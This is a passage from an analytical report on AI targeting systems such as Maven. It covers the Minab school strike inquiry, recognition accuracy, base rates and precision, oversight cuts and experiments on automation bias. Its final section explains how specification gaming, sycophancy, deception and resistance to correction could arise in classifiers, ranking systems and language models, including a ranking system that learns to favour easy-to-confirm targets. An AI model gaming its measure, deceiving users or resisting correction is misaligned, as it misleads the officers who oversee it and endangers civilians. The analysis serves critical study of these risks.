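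The Pentagon appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate the strike. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command still had it in July. That month, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such an incident.

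The DIA would traditionally carry out that review. It had assessed American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites without waiting for a formal request, and the results undermined Trump's claims of success. A source told CNN that Hegseth and the White House were angry. The agency's director later lost his job. This may have made officials reluctant to begin another unwelcome review, although CNN's sources don't establish that.

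Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell who approved the target, whether anyone requested extra vetting, or whether officers ignored warnings, as O'Connor says some reports allege. They also can't tell whether Claude summarised any document about the site. The Pentagon might be able to check that quickly in Maven's logs, if it kept them.

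### What changed afterwards

The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

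These changes address the known causes of the Minab error, and they suggest officials thought the platform could have done more to prevent it. But no public figures show how often the new checks catch a wrong entry or how many false alarms they raise. An officer who knows Maven now looks for inconsistencies may check less carefully when no warning appears.

Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence could cause another deadly mistake. Maven can't correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. If it flags a school that those databases list as a naval base, the error remains until a person reads the warning and corrects the entry.

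## Measured accuracy in target recognition and surveillance

Maven's recognition models identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. The models' accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times. These figures are at least two years old, and Maven's models may have improved since.

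The figures of 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts are also hard to interpret. The news summary *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes the analysts as working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army headquarters that began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. Neither account of the comparison explains what counted as a correct identification. If the test included 100 military vehicles and Maven recognised 60, it missed 40 while the analysts missed 16, but the number of farm lorries each mistook for army trucks would still be unknown. If 60% was instead the share of Maven's detections that were right, it was a measure of precision, like the 90% reported for Lavender, and the number of missed vehicles is unknown.

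Reports of Maven's early accuracy conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the project's first model could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that Maven's detections were wrong more than half the time during its early use in Somalia. These reports could both be true, because a model may be good at naming an object in a picture and still raise many false alarms when it searches hours of video.

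Measured accuracy also depends on what the evaluator counts. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the early models assessed each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off. The models also marked so many objects that the analysts in Somalia quickly stopped using them. Suppose a truck is in view for ten seconds, or about 300 frames, and the model recognises it in 180 of them. An evaluator could report 60% accuracy by counting frames or 100% by counting trucks.

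When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models were not adapted to snow or tanks. Manson recounts in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the models overnight, after which the models began to find Russian vehicles. She gives no figures for the improvement.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer percentages. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, writes in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the models distinguish objects "with high accuracy", which is too vague to compare with the 2024 data. Suppliers are more specific. In September 2025, the satellite company ICEYE and its partner SATIM advertised more than 90% accuracy for software that identifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles in radar images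 (*AI tool accelerates SAR image analysis with automated object detection*, Oxford, 2025). Radar works through cloud, so the software may avoid one of Maven's weaknesses, but the accuracy figure is the companies' own claim.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. His estimate comes from experience rather than a controlled test, but he sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

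### The Air Force model with 90% confidence

In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 Defense One article, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that worked well in ideal conditions. Its first data came from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% in the title was the program's own confidence in its answers, not a measured success rate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described the case slightly differently in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), saying that the Air Force thought the model was 90% accurate but that it was right only 25% of the time in practice.

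If the program's scores had been reliable, about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 would have been correct. An officer who trusted the scores would have expected about 10 errors per 100 such detections but got about 75. Raising the score threshold might not have helped much, because incorrect detections had high scores too.

Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that models fail this way when too much of their data comes from one viewpoint. A driverless-car company can film more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers therefore increasingly train models on artificial images, which may not match what a sensor picks up in a war.

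This example shows that a model can do well in one test and badly after a change in camera angle, with no warning in its scores. But Simpson gave only a rough figure, without a sample size, for one experimental program, so the figure isn't evidence that deployed models are usually wrong.

### Why rare targets lower precision

Even a reliable accuracy figure can mislead if real targets are rare, as happened when the army moved the truck classifier to a district with few military vehicles. Precision depends on three numbers: the share of people or objects that are targets (the base rate), the share of targets that the system finds (the detection rate), and the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The formula is:

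precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)]

Suppose an army uses a system to classify a million people, of whom 10,000 (1%) are members of an armed group. The system correctly flags 90% of the members, or 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990,000, or 49,500. It has classified about 95% of people correctly, but its precision, the share of flagged people who are members, is only about 15% (9,000 out of 58,500).

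Even if the system found all 10,000 members, precision would rise only to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it much more, to about 65%, but the list would still include 4,950 people by mistake.

The table shows how the same system, with a detection rate of 90%, would perform in different places.

| Share of people or objects that are targets | Precision with 5% of others wrongly flagged | Precision with 0.5% wrongly flagged |
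|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 67% | 95% |
| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 15% |

A developer would measure the 95% in the top row if half of its test images contained a target, even if an army later used the model where targets were far rarer.

Bateman and Manson discuss an argument that Manson has heard from people working on autonomous weapons for the Pacific, who expect to accept more risk from recognition software at sea than in a city because civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone. The base rate also helps to explain this argument, since even a mediocre model would have high precision if most of the remaining vessels were hostile. The argument depends on civilian ships having left, which the software can't ensure.

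### Phone records in Pakistan

Surveillance systems often search whole populations for a few people, so even a very low false-positive rate can flag many innocent people. In 2015, The Intercept published leaked slides about SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). SKYNET analysed the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda. It used clues such as where people travelled, whom they called and how often they swapped SIM cards.

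One version used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. With the threshold set to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people. Across 55 million people, that would be 99,000 false positives. A refined version lowered the rate to 0.008%, or 4,400 people. The slides don't give the true number of couriers. If there were 1,000 and each version found 500, precision, the share of flagged people who were couriers, would be about 0.5% for the first version and 10% for the second.

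Those rates are uncertain. According to a 2016 analysis in Ars Technica, the NSA had only seven known couriers, and it trained the model on six and checked whether it could find the seventh. Seven people are far too few to measure how many couriers a system would miss.

Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, had the highest score in the slides. He had interviewed al-Qaeda's leaders but denied belonging to the group. A journalist who travels to meet militants can leave much the same trail in phone records as a courier does, so more records of the same kind would not necessarily help distinguish them. An analyst who looked Zaidan up could have learned his profession in minutes, but checking 99,000 people with less public jobs would take much longer. The slides don't establish that a SKYNET score led to a strike.

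### Police flags in Xinjiang

Some surveillance systems have no measurable precision, because nobody has defined a correct answer. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police in Xinjiang, in north-western China, used with a surveillance system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to someone else, and officers had to investigate them and report back through the app. Many of these flags seemed to come from simple if-then rules rather than a model trained on examples.

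A rule that flags high electricity use can identify heavy users correctly every time without showing whether they are dangerous. Suppose 130 of the region's roughly 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims were planning violence, and the platform flagged 90% of them and only 1% of everybody else. It would flag 117 people who were planning violence and about 130,000 who were not, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. If the police counted every detention as a confirmed case, their records would make the platform look far more accurate than it was.

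Xinjiang's platform is a police system, but an army that scored a whole population would face the same difficulty. Human Rights Watch's main objection, however, is that the mass surveillance itself violates people's rights, which a more accurate platform would not change.

### How errors build up

Military platforms also pass the output of one model to the next. Toh and Ayoub warn that errors can cascade until a system identifies civilians as targets while overlooking real threats. If three steps are each right in 90% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). With six such steps, the figure falls to 53%.

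Errors are independent if a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice they are often connected. Fog might make one model miss a truck's outline, a second misidentify its type and a third lose track of it. The whole chain would be right 90% of the time if the three steps always failed on the same cases, and 70% of the time if no two ever failed on the same case. Its accuracy must lie between these limits, provided each step is 90% accurate when the army uses it.

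Accuracy measured in testing may not hold in war. Engineers might test a scoring model on correct translations, but during a war it would also receive bad ones. If the errors and unfamiliar conditions reduced each step's accuracy to 75%, three independent steps would all be right in only 42% of cases. Better models also can't fully make up for bad initial information, as the outdated record in Minab showed.

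Correlated errors are especially dangerous when an army treats two flags as confirmation. In the earlier example of a million people, the army might list only those whom two different systems both flag. Each system finds 90% of the armed group's members and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If their errors are independent, the list will contain 8,100 members and 2,475 other people, a precision of 77%. But if both systems rely on the same phone records, a man who borrows his militant brother's phone may look suspicious to both. In the worst case, the systems flag exactly the same people, and precision stays at 15% even though each name appears to be supported by two pieces of evidence.

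Mistakes can also occur after a system has found the right target. In 2025, the Air Force tested AI that drafts plans of attack, and some of the plans were unworkable. An official gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target in cloudy weather (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The errors were subtle, and subtle errors take more expertise to correct than blatant ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

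### Who tests American systems

NGA is responsible for some of the most relevant testing. In August 2024 it started a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models for national security work (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). The agency's director described accreditation as an evaluation of how developers build and test a model (Defense Daily, *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*). Such an evaluation could reveal that a test set has too many images from one angle, but it isn't the same as publishing a false-positive rate.

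MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that by 2025 NGA had accredited two models, including one in its own Maven programme, and had created a standard model card, a short document that typically describes a model's purpose, data and test results. A model card could contain much of what a system card for the truck classifier would need, but NGA's completed cards do not appear to be public.

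The Pentagon also has an independent office, DOT&E, that oversees the testing of weapons in realistic conditions. Its remit includes equipment that enables a critical combat capability, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). That remit is broad enough to include some targeting software. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

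The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some entries were merged. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly four. Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know well, or both. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The end of work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

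Programmes get even less attention if they use a fast-track route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps in buying weapons. DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff worry that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

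It's too early to measure how the cuts have affected test quality. DOT&E judged the tests adequate for 16 of the 26 systems it evaluated in fiscal year 2025, about the same share as in the previous nine years, but the cuts came only four months before the year ended. In ten of its 28 reports, it lacked enough data for a full assessment. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't show how well targeting AI was tested.

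With fewer independent testers, the Pentagon may have to rely more on its suppliers' own test results. Khlaaf told PBS that companies are often "grading their own homework" because they are the only ones who understand their systems. The AI Now Institute similarly sees a conflict of interest with Lavender, Gospel and similar systems, saying that only the providers know the details of how these systems were evaluated.

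### Whether low accuracy amounts to indiscriminate targeting

Khlaaf goes further in the Democracy Now! interview about her institute's project with Airwars, arguing that using a system that speeds up operations but has only 30% to 60% accuracy and reliability is "not really different from indiscriminate targeting". On PBS, she compared Maven to flipping a coin and put its average accuracy at 50% rather than the reported 60%.

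Comparing the software to a coin flip understates its performance. A coin is right half the time only when there are two equally likely answers, whereas a model choosing at random among ten types of vehicle would be right about 10% of the time. Even the system with 15% precision produces a list on which members of the armed group are 15 times as common as in the general population. That would be useful to an analyst deciding whom to investigate.

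The law of armed conflict broadly defines an indiscriminate attack as one that isn't directed at a specific military target, or that uses a weapon or method that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. The law sets no minimum accuracy for software, so a lot depends on what officers do when the software flags someone. If they carefully investigate all 58,500 people on the list and remove those flagged wrongly, their attacks could be lawful despite the software's errors. If they approve every name, about 85% of the people they target will not belong to the group, and Khlaaf's description will be hard to dispute. Kraus notes that one officer in Manson's book described agreeing with Maven's detections in a "rapid staccato", which sounds closer to approving every name.

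Defenders of the technology reply that people make terrible mistakes too. During the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike that didn't use Maven killed ten civilians, and one member of the Maven team blamed the deaths on delays in deploying AI. The Pentagon's own figures put Maven's accuracy at 60% and humans' at 84%, which contradicts another team member's claim that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But Maven can still do better in some cases despite its lower average. In Somalia, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, and Manson describes teams of five people watching drone video all day and missing a lot.

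If Maven misses 40% of objects, analysts miss 16%, and their misses are independent, only about 6% of objects will be missed by both. An analyst using the software could therefore do better than either alone. But an analyst who accepts every extra detection will also accept the software's false alarms. To find out whether the combination protects civilians, an army would have to give the same images to analysts, to the software and to analysts using the software, then compare how many civilian vehicles each flagged. The published figures don't include that comparison.

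Software that matches human accuracy could still lead to more civilian deaths if the army used it to attack more targets. If analysts wrongly identify 16% of 50 targets, they make eight mistakes. Software with the same error rate would make 160 if it allowed the army to attack 1,000.

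## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Armies that use inaccurate software usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly with volunteers and invented tasks. The results range from cadets rarely following bad advice to volunteers following it more than half the time.

### Telling friendly planes from enemy ones

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a plane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five planes with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. They had 10 or 7 seconds to identify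 each plane, and some of its features were partly or fully hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants in eight of the nine versions received advice, which they could follow or ignore. In the other version, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey attributed the advice to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The experiment therefore tests how people react to advice they believe comes from AI, but it can't show how a real classifier goes wrong.

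Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

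The switching rates alone can't establish that, because about half of the advice was right, so a changed answer wasn't necessarily a mistake. Better evidence comes from the people who had done badly in practice. When they changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, those with little AI background were right about 50% of the time, and those with the most background were right nearly 70% of the time.

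The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser with extensive training, so it's hard to say how much of their reliance was excessive.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 took part in return for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

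The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the plane to work out the answer.

| | Cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
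| Modelled rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials (20 of 516), but the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials. In those trials, they followed it about 8% of the time (20 of about 258). The public followed wrong advice in 9% of all trials (143 of 1,592), or about 18% of those in which the advice was wrong (143 of about 796). The researchers' statistical model, which covers only trials with wrong advice, puts the cadets' rate at 8.3%. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, which makes little difference to these rates. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know how often reviewers will accept a bad recommendation.

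Even those figures may be too low, because they seem to include trials in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so there was nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets received wrong advice after a right first answer about 200 times, and they gave up the right answer in about 10% of those cases. By the same estimate, members of the public gave it up in about 35% of roughly 410 cases.

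The results on algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. But they appear to have counted people who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it. They analysed 516 of the cadets' trials, close to the 524 or so expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine versions). If 77% of first answers were right, cadets already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the roughly 258 trials where it was correct. Most of their 229 apparent rejections may therefore have been agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm.

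It's also unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI helped, but say they can't prove it. In their model, none of AI background, trust in AI or practice score clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets all attended one American academy and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Any of these differences could matter. The cadets also made only 20 mistakes, so their error rate is uncertain.

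Most targeting decisions are much harder to check than the identification of these planes. A cadet could check an answer in seconds by comparing the wing with a guide, but Christo's phone records could not establish whether he belonged to the enemy force, however long someone studied them. The participants were also students rather than serving officers, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

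The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. An officer might make this error if Maven showed no warning about a school and the officer assumed someone had checked the building.

### Surveys of trust

Kahn and colleagues also asked both groups what they thought of AI. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, more disagreed than agreed, by 7 points. The cadets were more worried that AI is dangerous, but also more likely to see many beneficial uses for it. Earlier surveys of American cadets and military personnel by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow similarly found that respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how armies should use and oversee it.

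These attitudes are mildly reassuring, but they may not predict what an officer will do. In the West Point study, general trust in AI didn't clearly predict who would follow wrong advice. An officer can be sceptical of AI and still approve its targets because a commander has ordered it.

### When the evidence is hard to check

People gave in to AI far more often in a task where they couldn't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers played drone operators in 12 trials. Each trial showed them eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. The volunteers then answered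 again and decided whether to fire a missile.

When a robot disagreed with them, volunteers reversed their answers 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67% of the time in an online version with 423. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were right, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. The robot had told the volunteers it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference, since even a version that answered in a text box changed people's minds 65% of the time.

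These rates are shares of disagreements, so they are best compared with the rough estimate of 10% for the cadets, not the published 3.9%. The volunteers weren't soldiers, so training could explain some of the gap. But the young members of the public in the plane experiment hadn't trained at West Point either, and they gave up right answers in only about a third of disagreements, which suggests that the difficulty of checking also matters.

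Lyell and Coiera's (2017) review of earlier research, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias among people doing a single task whose results were hard to verify, although researchers had mostly attributed it to multitasking. Few of the studies it covered had tested whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a group working without automation.

Explaining the machine's output doesn't reliably help people catch its errors. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with nearly 20,000 participants and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. If the truck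 classifier drew a box around the canvas cover that had raised a vehicle's score, an officer might find this persuasive without learning whether the truck was military.

Romeo and Conti describe earlier findings that users often stop examining a system's output closely once they consider it highly reliable. The army can still be better off when this happens. Suppose the truck classifier makes 20 mistakes in every 100 proposals, and an alert officer catches 15. Its replacement makes only two, but the officer has stopped checking and catches neither. Two mistakes now get through instead of five. But if snow falls and the new model starts making 20 mistakes, all 20 may get through.

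*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the same danger in medicine. In its example, a usually reliable model assigns a low risk of cancer with high confidence in an unfamiliar case, and a busy doctor doesn't investigate further. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions will lose concentration and eventually the skill to supervise it. That is plausible, but a 12-minute survey like the one at West Point can't test it.

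### The Patriot and the USS *Vincennes*

American forces have used automated air defence for decades, and some of the mistakes made with it have been fatal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems can track aircraft, identify threats and fire without human input, but the two services ran them differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgment. The Navy taught Aegis crews that parts of the system could fail and assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft.

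During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. They had fired only 11 times, according to Breaking Defense. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the decision was left to a person, who confirmed the system's mistake. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

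The crews showed automation bias, but they were also following training that had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A different crew with the same training might well have made the same decision.

People can also misreport what a machine gets right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. A later analysis found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack.

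Kahn and colleagues' West Point study treats this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. The 2024 comparison suggests that the crew may never have taken the information in, which would be confusion under stress rather than algorithm aversion. In either case, training the crew to be sceptical of the system didn't save the passengers.

These accidents can't establish which approach is safer, since both services have also used their systems successfully for decades. In some jobs it's best to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer is more reliable. The Navy can test a launch repeatedly and see at once whether it worked, whereas an army may never find out that it bombed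 the wrong house.

### Why the cadets and the field reports differ

The cadets' low error rate seems inconsistent with reports from Gaza, where one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced. One possible explanation is that orders, workload and quotas matter more than any individual's bias. Kahn and colleagues make part of this argument when they note that if an army orders its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with a biased operator.

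Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things. If 90% of a system's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer will approve 90% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove over-reliance. In the plane experiment, the advice was wrong half the time, which gave participants more chances to notice a problem. Officers who see one error in ten proposals have less reason to stay alert.

Orders are the best-supported explanation for why people miss the machine's errors. Israeli officers said they no longer had to examine the evidence behind Lavender's ratings, and US Army guidance made automatic engagement normal for Patriot crews. But neither case includes a similar group with different orders, so neither shows how many mistakes better orders would have prevented.

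The evidence on workload is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that earlier reviews linked time pressure and heavy workloads to over-reliance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, but participants also missed mistakes that the software hadn't flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. Neither complex tasks nor interruptions affected these over-reliance errors. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds increased switching by only about 3 percentage points. None of these tasks resembles checking dozens of names a day for weeks.

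The claim that quotas discourage careful checking has the least evidence. Israeli officers said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, which could plausibly have that effect, but none of the experiments described here rewarded people for approving more targets.

Holbrook and colleagues' results also suggest that the organisation is not the only cause of over-reliance. Their volunteers had no quota, no orders to obey the robot and no time limit, yet they gave in to it most of the time. People can therefore rely far too heavily on a machine without any outside pressure, at least when they have no way to check its answer.

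An army also decides what evidence its reviewers see. Even a careful officer couldn't have worked out whether a man was a militant from only a recording of his voice. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend guidance and training so that staff keep assessing a system's output critically, but training won't help much if staff don't have the evidence to do so.

The explanation is therefore probably right about orders, unproven for workload and quotas, and incomplete without access to evidence. The cadets' 8.3% looks more like a best case than a forecast for war. The explanation can't yet be applied to Minab because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed what the commander who approved the strike saw.

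### An experiment that could decide it

An army could test these explanations with 160 serving officers and fictional files. Each officer would review 100 proposed targets, ten of them wrong, and approve or reject each one. Researchers would randomly vary five conditions.

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the proposals | Software | Human analyst |
| Orders | Check each target independently | Accept unless there is an obvious error |
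| Time per file | Three minutes | 20 seconds |
| Quota | None | Superiors rate officers by targets approved |
| Evidence | Original messages, images and records | A score and a short summary |

This gives 32 combinations, with five officers in each. Each condition would split the 1,600 reviews of wrong proposals into two groups of 800. That should be enough to detect a rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 15%, unless some officers are much more careful than others.

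If trust in machines is the main problem, officers will approve more wrong proposals from the software than identical ones from an analyst, even with plenty of time, full evidence and no quota. If orders, workload and quotas matter more, officers will approve wrong proposals from the software and the analyst at similar rates, and strict quotas or short deadlines will raise both rates. Holbrook and colleagues' results suggest that taking away the original evidence could increase wrong approvals the most.

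The researchers would also need to count correct proposals that officers rejected, because an officer who rejects everything will never approve a wrong target. Some files should contain a sign that a building is a school, but the software should give no warning about it. This would test for errors of omission, which the West Point study couldn't do.

Recording which documents each officer opened would be useful. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence against it from people who know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. An army could help the first group by giving them more time or making them open the file. The second group might need different training or a second reviewer.

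*Check the box!*, an earlier experiment on software for choosing job candidates, measured checking in this way. Participants warned about system errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one set of detailed pages, compared with 55 seconds for those told they were responsible for the decision and 48 seconds for the control group. But the warned group spent much less time than the control group on another set of pages. Each group had only about 30 people, and their times varied widely, so the experiment is weak evidence that warnings make people more careful.

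An experiment with a fixed set of files would still miss some problems. Probasco and colleagues expect officers to use broad language-model systems for tasks that nobody has tested, but officers couldn't do that in an experiment where researchers chose every task. A day in a laboratory also couldn't reproduce months of fear and exhaustion.

Records from real operations could fill some of these gaps. If the Israeli army kept Lavender's logs, investigators could draw a random sample of approvals from before and after the army reportedly dropped the evidence checks. They could then establish independently who each person was and compare the error rates, though they would also have to account for any change in Lavender's threshold.

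## Which alignment concepts apply to narrow systems

Some of the faults alignment researchers look for are possible only in a system that can plan or can tell when someone is testing it, so a vehicle classifier can't have them. Others can arise in any system whose training goal differs from what people wanted. The table covers three kinds of model in a targeting platform: a classifier, a ranking system (which puts people or objects in order, for example by military value) and a language model.

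| Concept | What it requires | Classifier | Ranking system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | A training goal that differs from the intended one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A learned aim that matches the intended one only in training | In a simpler form | In a simpler form | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Information about what the user wants, and training that rewards pleasing the user | No | Only through retraining | Yes |
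| Deception | Some representation of what people believe, and a reason to mislead them | No | No | Yes |
| Outputs people can't easily check | Nothing, because it depends on the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to correction | An aim, and the ability to plan to protect it | No | No | Possible if it can take actions |

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming happens when a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. It requires no planning or awareness. Training adjusts a model to improve its score, so it will favour a useless model over a useful one if the useless model scores higher.

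With its threshold at 0.7, the truck classifier missed ten army trucks and wrongly flagged 95 civilian vehicles, a total of 105 errors. A model that flagged nothing would make only 50 errors, because the district has only 50 army trucks. If the training goal simply counts errors, the model that flags nothing scores better. Engineers could fix this by counting each miss as three errors, which would give the classifier a penalty of 125 and the model that flags nothing a penalty of 150. But if they counted each miss as 100 errors, a model that flagged every vehicle would have a penalty of 950, lower than the classifier's 1,095. As with the threshold, the army has to choose the weight, because the right value can't be determined from the data.

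Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a decision-support system that learns to rank low-value targets first because they are easy to confirm. They are writing about advanced general-purpose models, but a simple ranking system could do the same. For example, engineers might train one to predict which proposals officers will approve. If officers approve 95% of junior suspects after a quick look but only 40% of suspected commanders, whose files take longer to check, the system will rank the junior suspects first. There is no public evidence that a deployed system has learned to do this.

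Some military researchers encourage this behaviour. Wood and colleagues describe Gamebreaker, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched in 2020 to have AI find and exploit flaws in war games. That is a good way to improve a game, but a planning tool that learned its tactics in a simulator might exploit similar flaws without anyone noticing. If the simulator ignores civilian deaths, a plan that kills hundreds of civilians will score as well as one that kills none.

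### Goal misgeneralisation

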